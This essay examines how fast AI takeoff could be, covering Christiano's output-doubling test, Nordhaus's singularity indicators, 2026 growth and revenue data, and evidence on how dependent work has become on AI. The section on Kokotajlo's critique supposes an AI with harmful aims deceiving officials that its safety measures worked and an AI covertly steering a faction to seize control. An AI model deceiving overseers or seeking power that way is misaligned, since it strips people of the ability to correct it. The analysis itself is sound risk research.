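The first one-year doubling begins in year 5, when AI's output equals everyone else's. Over the four years before that, total output grew 1.98-fold, just short of a doubling. By this test, the takeoff is therefore fast, even though people have already lived through years of 7%, 20% and 50% growth.

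If AI's output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only 12.5 units. A year later AI produces 125, and the total has gone from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before that doubling began, total output grew by about 12.5%, nearly all of it in the last year. If AI's output grows 2.5-fold a year, it has to reach 200 units before total output can double in a year. By then the total has grown 2.9-fold in four years, well over a doubling, so takeoff is slow.

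The tripling case is so close to the threshold between fast and slow takeoff that ordinary economic growth can change its classification. If people's own output grows by 3% a year, total output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before the doubling, and the same AI progress counts as slow.

AI's output follows a smooth exponential curve in all these cases. The test measures how fast that output is growing when it begins to rival everyone else's, and the dividing line is roughly threefold growth a year. It doesn't measure how capable the AI is or whether its abilities arrived in a jump.

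Christiano accepted much of this. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but assigned almost all of that probability to outcomes that only narrowly met the test. He gave less than 10% to a much more abrupt change.

Christiano also expects real economies to be slower than the simple sum implies. People and AI do different things well, so they produce more together than they would separately. This lets AI raise output while it is still weak and spreads growth over more years. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks will alone make takeoff clearly slow. Chips and buildings also take time to produce, and investors can't keep multiplying their spending forever. Another participant in the discussion thought people would add so little to what AI could do alone that the simple sum was close enough.

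### Could people lose control before growth rises?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to using world output at all. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That would probably be a drawn-out period, and it could begin years before or after growth rises. Growth and loss of control would both result from AI's abilities, but possibly from different abilities and with different delays.

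AI might take off before it changes the economy, and price is one reason. To speed up the world economy, AI has to replace many workers, so it has to be cheaper than they are. An AI that secretly directs a political faction could cost $1 million a day and still be worth running. Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Cortés needed two years to conquer Mexico, while a company with a new kind of robot might spend that long designing it and building a factory.

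An AI with harmful aims might need to do even less. If it could persuade the people in charge that its safety measures had worked, and that anyone asking for more was paranoid, its position would improve over time. The technology might also never reach the market. In a cold war, each superpower might keep its best AI for itself, and economic output would change little as a result.

Kokotajlo also describes a case in which people could take false reassurance from world output. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though people lost control near the start.

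He would rather call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, there are small failures to learn from, many different AI systems, widespread alarm, several competing projects and a world that is already strange. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but two observers could easily disagree about whether the world was strange enough. He thinks the stock-market value of leading AI companies would be a better measure than world output because investors try to look ahead.

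Kokotajlo's historical evidence is colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output had barely begun to accelerate. A commenter on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was quick for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output.

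Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read the essay and still expected growth to rise before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so firms could install one generation and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one arrived. That is plausible for software, which a firm can update overnight, but less so for robots.

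One could also reply to Kokotajlo that AI has far more ways to be useful than ways to seize power, so usefulness should come first. He answers that noticeably faster world growth might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably do the few needed for a takeover. Nobody knows in what order AI will learn these tasks. His scenarios show that steady growth wouldn't prove people were safe, but not that loss of control is likely to come first.

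### Why output lags behind ability

Firms have to reorganise before AI helps them much, and this work can make them look less productive at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It takes ten of them off their usual jobs to prepare its records for AI, redesign procedures and retrain colleagues. Output falls to 90 units, and statisticians see a 10% fall in productivity because they count all 100 workers' hours but mostly don't count the new procedures as output.

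Two years later, the reorganisation is finished and all 100 workers together produce 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but the real improvement on the original 100 units is 20%. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Economic historians have described similar delays with steam engines and electric dynamos. If AI follows the same pattern, productivity could look disappointing when firms are adopting it fastest.

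Tasks that AI can't do, or isn't allowed to do, hold output back for longer. If design makes up 5% of the cost of a house, free and perfect design makes houses only 5% cheaper. People still have to lay the bricks and approve the plans. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers that governments might keep AI from changing housing or medicine. The world could then have very strong AI tools without extraordinary growth, and the post suggests finding another term for that outcome. But governments might relent as the stakes rose. A country that gives up one percentage point of growth to protect existing jobs might be less willing to give up 20, especially if its neighbours accepted the technology.

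The delay that matters most for takeoff depends on how laboratories use their own AI. Christiano notes that a large share of AI systems might work on AI research, whereas very few people do. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million automated researchers, which would equal about 0.6% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. A feedback loop could therefore start while AI was still too small a part of the economy to show up in output figures.

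Whether takeoff looked fast or slow would then depend on how economists valued that research. If they valued it at what laboratories pay for it, it might be a tiny part of world output until very late. If they could value it at what it would eventually be worth, output would rise much earlier, and Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would be fairly unlikely on that measure. No statistical office can do this, because it would have to know in advance how takeoff turned out.

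### Can slow adoption limit takeoff?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that slow adoption limits AI's effects, which they expect to unfold over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. The last step can go only as fast as people, firms and institutions change. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years.

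If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI model could improve enormously in a laboratory and have little effect outside it until hospitals, courts and factories had learned to use it. Their argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can find the faults only through real use, as with self-driving cars. It is a good reason to expect impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff.

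Slow adoption across the economy is much weaker evidence about capability takeoff than about economic change, because an AI laboratory faces few of the obstacles that a hospital does. Its staff build the tool themselves, they can change their procedures in an afternoon, and no regulator has to approve a better training method. Adoption can also be quick in one place while it is slow overall. Studies of electrification found that once the technology was worth adopting, productivity rose rapidly where firms adopted it.

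Anyone who concludes that adoption limits every takeoff that *matters* must also believe that an AI few people use has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this. They distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power to affect the world, and expect ordinary controls to keep that power limited. Kokotajlo's scenarios are mostly attempts to find exceptions, in which an AI needs only one faction, army or company to adopt it. If such exceptions are realistic, slow adoption in the rest of the economy gives much less protection.

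### Nordhaus's search for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American statistics. He examined what would happen if firms could easily replace workers with "information capital", such as computers and software, which keeps getting better and cheaper. He used aircraft to show how this differs from ordinary automation. Output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but when it needs none, the number of pilots no longer limits output.

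He used six tests. The results below come from an earlier version of his paper, with data to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labour (an elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes: up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
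| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, although the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Faulty statistics are hiding a productivity boom in industries that use information technology | No |

Nordhaus then extrapolated the two positive results. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when about 80% of income goes to capital. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015, and at its recent rate of increase it would reach 80% around 2100. The projection for information capital put the singularity more than a century away.

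*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses Nordhaus's conclusion alongside economic models that allow much faster change, including one by Erdil and colleagues in which growth could exceed 30% a year in 2045. The models differ mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do. Many of them produce explosive growth if AI lets capital take over work that now needs people. Nordhaus examined whether this had started to happen and found that it mostly hadn't, using data from before today's language models.

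His projections assume that the old trends continue, but a takeoff would break them. Four years before the first one-year doubling in the tripling example, AI produces only about 1% as much as people do, so all six tests could easily come out negative. The tests are better at confirming a transformation that has begun than at ruling out one a few years away.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats the exercise every month with indicators based on Nordhaus's. Its update of 1 July 2026 found no decisive evidence of a transformation. The lab tracks several indicators so that one unusual series can't decide the result, and it uses fixed rules to grade how strongly each one points to takeoff. It also warns that even positive results wouldn't prove explosive growth was coming.

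### Growth and revenue in late 2026

World output is still growing at about 3% a year, far below the 10% that Christiano expected in some year before AI takes off. The most hopeful figures come from the United States, where Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% (reported in Fortune, 2026). He calls this the start of a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve.

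A labour shortage could produce a similar figure. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. Growth in capital input fell too, which is odd if firms were replacing workers with machines. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low. That raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive. One good year is weak evidence when there are so many other explanations.

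AI can also raise GDP before it does any useful work, because building a data centre counts as output. The Nightly cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that others think the contribution was small, because GDP leaves out imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on imported chips, American GDP rises by only $4 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once it excluded the effect of such investment. So far, most of AI's visible effect on growth seems to come from the investment needed to build it.

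The spending does show what some well-informed companies expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, and from forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify the investment, and find that it would add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Even at the top of that range, with ordinary growth included, the economy would not double by then.

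Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the low end of that range the most useful for decisions. In that case, AI grows from roughly 3% of GDP to 8%. The brief adds that the whole estimate is too high if companies are overbuilding, perhaps because each fears losing a race that only one can win.

AI revenue has grown much faster than GDP. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Christiano had guessed that all large general-purpose AI systems together would earn about $1 billion in 2023.

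Suppose the AI industry now earns three times as much as Anthropic, or about $200 billion a year. That would be past the $100 billion mark in Christiano's rough calculation, but only 0.2% of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Revenue would have to grow 50-fold to reach $10 trillion, the bottom of the range he associates with a slow takeoff. If it tripled every year, that would take about three and a half years.

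This growth supports Christiano's prediction that people would pay large sums for weaker AI. But by Todd's count, the leading companies' combined revenue more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If AI's output kept growing that quickly until it rivalled that of the rest of the economy, takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's test. He expects growth to slow before then, partly because investment is already large.

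Revenue is also a rough measure of output. It leaves out the AI work that laboratories do for themselves, and it can count the same work twice when one company resells another's AI.

If revenue is roughly the right measure, though, AI that tripled its output every year from 0.2% of the world economy would add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 3.5 in the third. World growth often varies by about a point anyway, so economists might not be sure of the change until the third year. The first one-year doubling of the world economy would begin between two and three years after that. If AI's output grew tenfold a year, the doubling would begin in less than two years, and economists would have less than a year's warning.

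## How would an observer recognise that work has come to depend on AI?

Changes in how people work should appear before a rise in world economic growth, because a firm can reorganise an office around AI long before this affects GDP. If Christiano is right, a lot of work should come to depend on AI while the systems are still fairly weak.

Embedding is how far people have arranged their work around AI, so that removing it would stop or seriously slow the work. One test is to imagine switching off every AI system for a week, then estimate how much of the work would stop and how long people would need to get back to their usual pace without AI. The test has to cover every system because when only one company's model fails, its users can switch to another.

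An observer can't tell from productivity alone whether work has come to depend on AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept working at their new, faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. Conversely, an office that produces no more than it used to can still depend on AI if its staff have forgotten how to do the work.

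### Five levels in one office

Suppose a company has ten clerks who can each process 200 invoices a week by hand. The company grows as they use AI more, and at the third level and above it receives 4,000 invoices a week.

| Level | How the office works | What an observer would see | Invoices processed in a week without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Occasional use | A clerk sometimes asks a chatbot to word an awkward letter | A few accounts, with long gaps between uses | All |
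| 2. Regular use | Clerks use AI daily to translate invoices and draft queries, and each processes 220 a week | Daily use, but the same staff and procedures | 91% |
| 3. Delegated tasks that people check | AI matches each invoice to an order, a clerk checks every match, and each clerk gets through 400 a week | A person's approval on each piece of AI work | 50% |
| 4. Work rebuilt around AI | Three clerks look only at invoices that AI flags as unusual | Fewer staff, new job descriptions, and payments that nobody has checked | 15% |
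| 5. Work that cannot proceed without AI | Nobody remembers the manual procedure, and the old software is gone | No working fallback | None |

Recovery also gets harder at each level. At the second level, some overtime would clear the backlog. At the fourth, the company would need 17 more clerks to keep up by hand, and at the fifth, it would first have to work out what those clerks should do. But if the AI came back after a week, it might clear the backlog in a day, so even an office that depends heavily on AI could suffer a delay but lose little work.

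A firm can be at different levels for different jobs. A business that sells a chatbot built on another company's model is at the fifth level for its main product, since it would have nothing to sell if the model stopped working, but its accountants may still be at the first level.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes was 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May.

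Older figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI that firms used to produce goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). The writer Dror Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* against treating the jump when the question changed as pure growth.

Firms' plans to use AI have been a fairly good guide to their later use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 22% of firms were expected to be using AI within six months. The July figure matched, and plans for the first half of 2025 had also been about right. A sudden rise in planned use would therefore be worth taking seriously.

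The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to the share of work that involves it. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth firm has 910. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. In the real survey, weighting firms by employment raises the winter figure from 18% to 32%. Poleg's charts show that in August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

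Estimates of AI use also depend on who is asked. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. Some employees probably use it without their firm's knowledge. Managers' own use may also be a poor guide to their staff's, because a survey that Imas cites in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* found that managers use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers.

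None of these surveys separates the first level from the fifth. A firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan last week counts the same as one that can't pay its suppliers without AI. Counting the licences a firm has bought is even less useful, because people may never use them. At one software company that paid for unlimited use of two AI coding tools, about a fifth of the developers in the main analysis had no recorded use of either, though some may have left before the tools arrived.

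### Handing over whole tasks

Records of what people ask AI to do are better evidence of delegation. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with Claude. The share in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% at the start of 2025 to 39% that August, then fell somewhat. These records show that people are delegating work, but not whether they check the results or could have done the work themselves.

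Large companies are also giving more work to AI agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be paying for a reorganisation that will bring profits later, or they may be installing agents that don't help much. The survey doesn't show which, and both figures are self-reported.

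A trial that METR began in August 2025 gives more direct evidence of reliance. Experienced software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% were leaving some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

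METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most could still have done the work by hand. They seem to have been at the third level, able to work without AI but very reluctant to.

Asking people how much they need AI gives less reliable answers. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries and some people offered to give up more than their whole salary.

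The same respondents reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. Speed can rise more than value because people can use AI to quickly make things that weren't worth making, such as a polished chart that nobody needed. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

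### When people stop checking

Once AI produces more work than people can check, a firm has to hire more checkers, slow down or let some of the work through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

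The company did not reach its goal until the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of them as written by AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with that of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

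Human reviewers couldn't keep up when the company began producing about three times as many changes. They reviewed more changes in total than before, but the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote only about three reviews with comments a month, so the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. A growing number of changes went in without any person other than the author having looked at them.

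This company was between the third and fourth levels by the switch-off test. Without AI, its developers would write much less code and lose most of their reviewers, although they would also have far less to review. They had worked mostly without AI until early 2025, so they could probably go back to their old pace. The company depended on AI in general more than on any one product. It dropped Cursor, its first AI coding tool, in February 2026 after most developers had moved to Claude Code.

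AI was more embedded in some parts of the company than in others. Adopting it raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. A firm might therefore look highly dependent on AI in its new products while its oldest and perhaps most important systems barely use it.

Falling human review is a useful sign of the fourth level, but it can have other causes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for heavy users of agents ("fleet operators"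 in the paper) fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Much of this code comes from people outside the projects, which makes the lack of review more surprising.

Another possible sign is that people take on work they couldn't do alone. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, followed 5,838 developers and found that adopting Claude Code led them to use 0.83 more programming languages a month on average. Some may be learning those languages, but a count of languages doesn't show how many may instead be building up programs that they couldn't repair during an outage.

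### More code than software

Producing more with AI doesn't always mean finishing more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made these gains:

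| Measure | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for people to use) | 30% |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so one is a very poor replacement for the other. If both mattered equally at some stage, unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

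If these developers lost AI in a switch-off test and went back to their old pace, they would make 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases. An observer who counted commits would greatly overestimate how much users would lose.

Users may not have gained much so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be more valuable.

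The technology publisher O'Reilly reports a similar pattern at CircleCI, which runs automatic tests on code. Test runs rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% less code to the main version of its product.

### Are firms hiring fewer young people?

If firms have rebuilt their work around AI, some should need fewer junior staff. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same jobs fared better. In their August 2026 update, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and they don't claim that AI is putting people in general out of work.

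Critics point out that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, at about the time ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect everyone there equally but not one that hits junior programmers hardest, and firms often respond to hard times by hiring fewer beginners. The timing and the pattern across jobs fit an effect of AI, but the payroll records don't show which firms had handed junior work to AI.

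Danish records show no comparable effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official data on earnings and hours. They ruled out average effects on either larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, even though most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot schemes. Workers had taken on new tasks, including overseeing AI. Firms can therefore reorganise work with little change in pay or hours, so steady employment doesn't prove that AI is only shallowly embedded in work. The Danish results also cover an earlier period, before coding agents were common, so the two studies could both be right.

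If firms stop training beginners, they could become more dependent on AI years later, when experienced staff retire and nobody else has learned to do the work without it.

### Bans and outages

The best evidence comes from cases where people lost access. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted about four weeks. Economists have since compared Italian developers' GitHub activity with that of developers in nearby countries and reached three quite different results.

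In an early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. That figure covers only software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation. The chance that such a person released software on a given day fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, but their total activity didn't change measurably.

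The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covering more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced developers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

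Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that four days is too short because software projects move in longer cycles. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4% and developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They treat the second drop as a loss of learning, but it could also mean that some developers had needed ChatGPT to work in those languages at all.

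Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, and could reach ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and think they made little difference. Even if the true effect was twice the estimate, it would fit the second level, where people lose some speed but carry on. This is unsurprising because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time.

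More recent outages suggest deeper reliance, at least in one unusual trade. Wu compared a record of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 with the activity of people who write programs to profit from price differences and similar opportunities on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program, though the true fall could plausibly be from 8% to 51%.

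Two days later the number was again down by a third, perhaps because programs that people would have started writing during the outage weren't ready. By the third day it had recovered. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15%, though by one of Wu's two methods there may have been no change. The same people's other programs appeared at roughly the normal rate, which makes it less likely that some general disruption coincided with the outages.

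Programs already running mostly kept trading during outages, because they don't use an AI model to trade. One type of transaction became less common, for reasons Wu couldn't establish. Work can therefore depend on AI at one stage and not at another. If AI disappeared for a week, these traders would keep earning money from old programs but fall behind on new ones.

The difference between 6.4% and a third doesn't show that dependence has grown fivefold, because the two figures cover different people and outages of different lengths. Short outages tend to exaggerate dependence, because many people will wait eight hours for a service to return even if they could do the work by hand. Long bans tend to understate it, because people find substitutes when a service disappears for a month. A week without any AI would be more informative than either, but that has never happened. When Claude Fable 5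 was suspended in June 2026, customers could still use other models.

Stories about outages are much weaker evidence. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a start-up founder's claim that productivity in Silicon Valley dropped by 90% after Claude failed on 24 February 2026, but no measurement supports that number. Complaint counts have a similar weakness. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the website Downdetector received 314,996 complaints about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, after almost none in early 2025. Claude had many more users by then and failed more often, so the rise is weak evidence of how much any one user depended on it.

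A firm could test its dependence on AI by having staff work without it for a few days. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers had knowledge workers go without language models for four days, keep diaries and then give interviews. People often notice how much they rely on a technology only when it breaks, so this test could reveal habits that a survey would miss. The firm would learn more by also recording how much work got done.

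### Readings to update each year

An observer can compare the following figures with the rise in capability scores over the same year. In late 2026, many software developers seem to have reached the third level and some are moving into the fourth, while most American firms don't report using AI.

| Reading | Latest figure | Work is gradually coming to depend on AI if... | Capability is running ahead of use if... |
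|---|---|---|---|
| American firms that use AI | 22% in July 2026 | The share keeps rising, and firms delegate more | The share stalls while capability scores climb |
| Large firms scaling up agents, and respondents reporting any effect on profit | 40% and 37% | Both rise | Only the first rises, as it did in the past year |
| Increase in commits and in releases after developers adopt AI | 180% and 30% | The gap narrows | The gap widens |
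| Pull requests that a person reviews, at the company He and colleagues studied | 68%, down from 89% | The share falls without more faults | The share stays high because people can't trust AI's work |
| Fall in new work on the day of a long outage | About a third, among Wu's traders | Ordinary offices suffer similar falls | Most offices carry on as usual |
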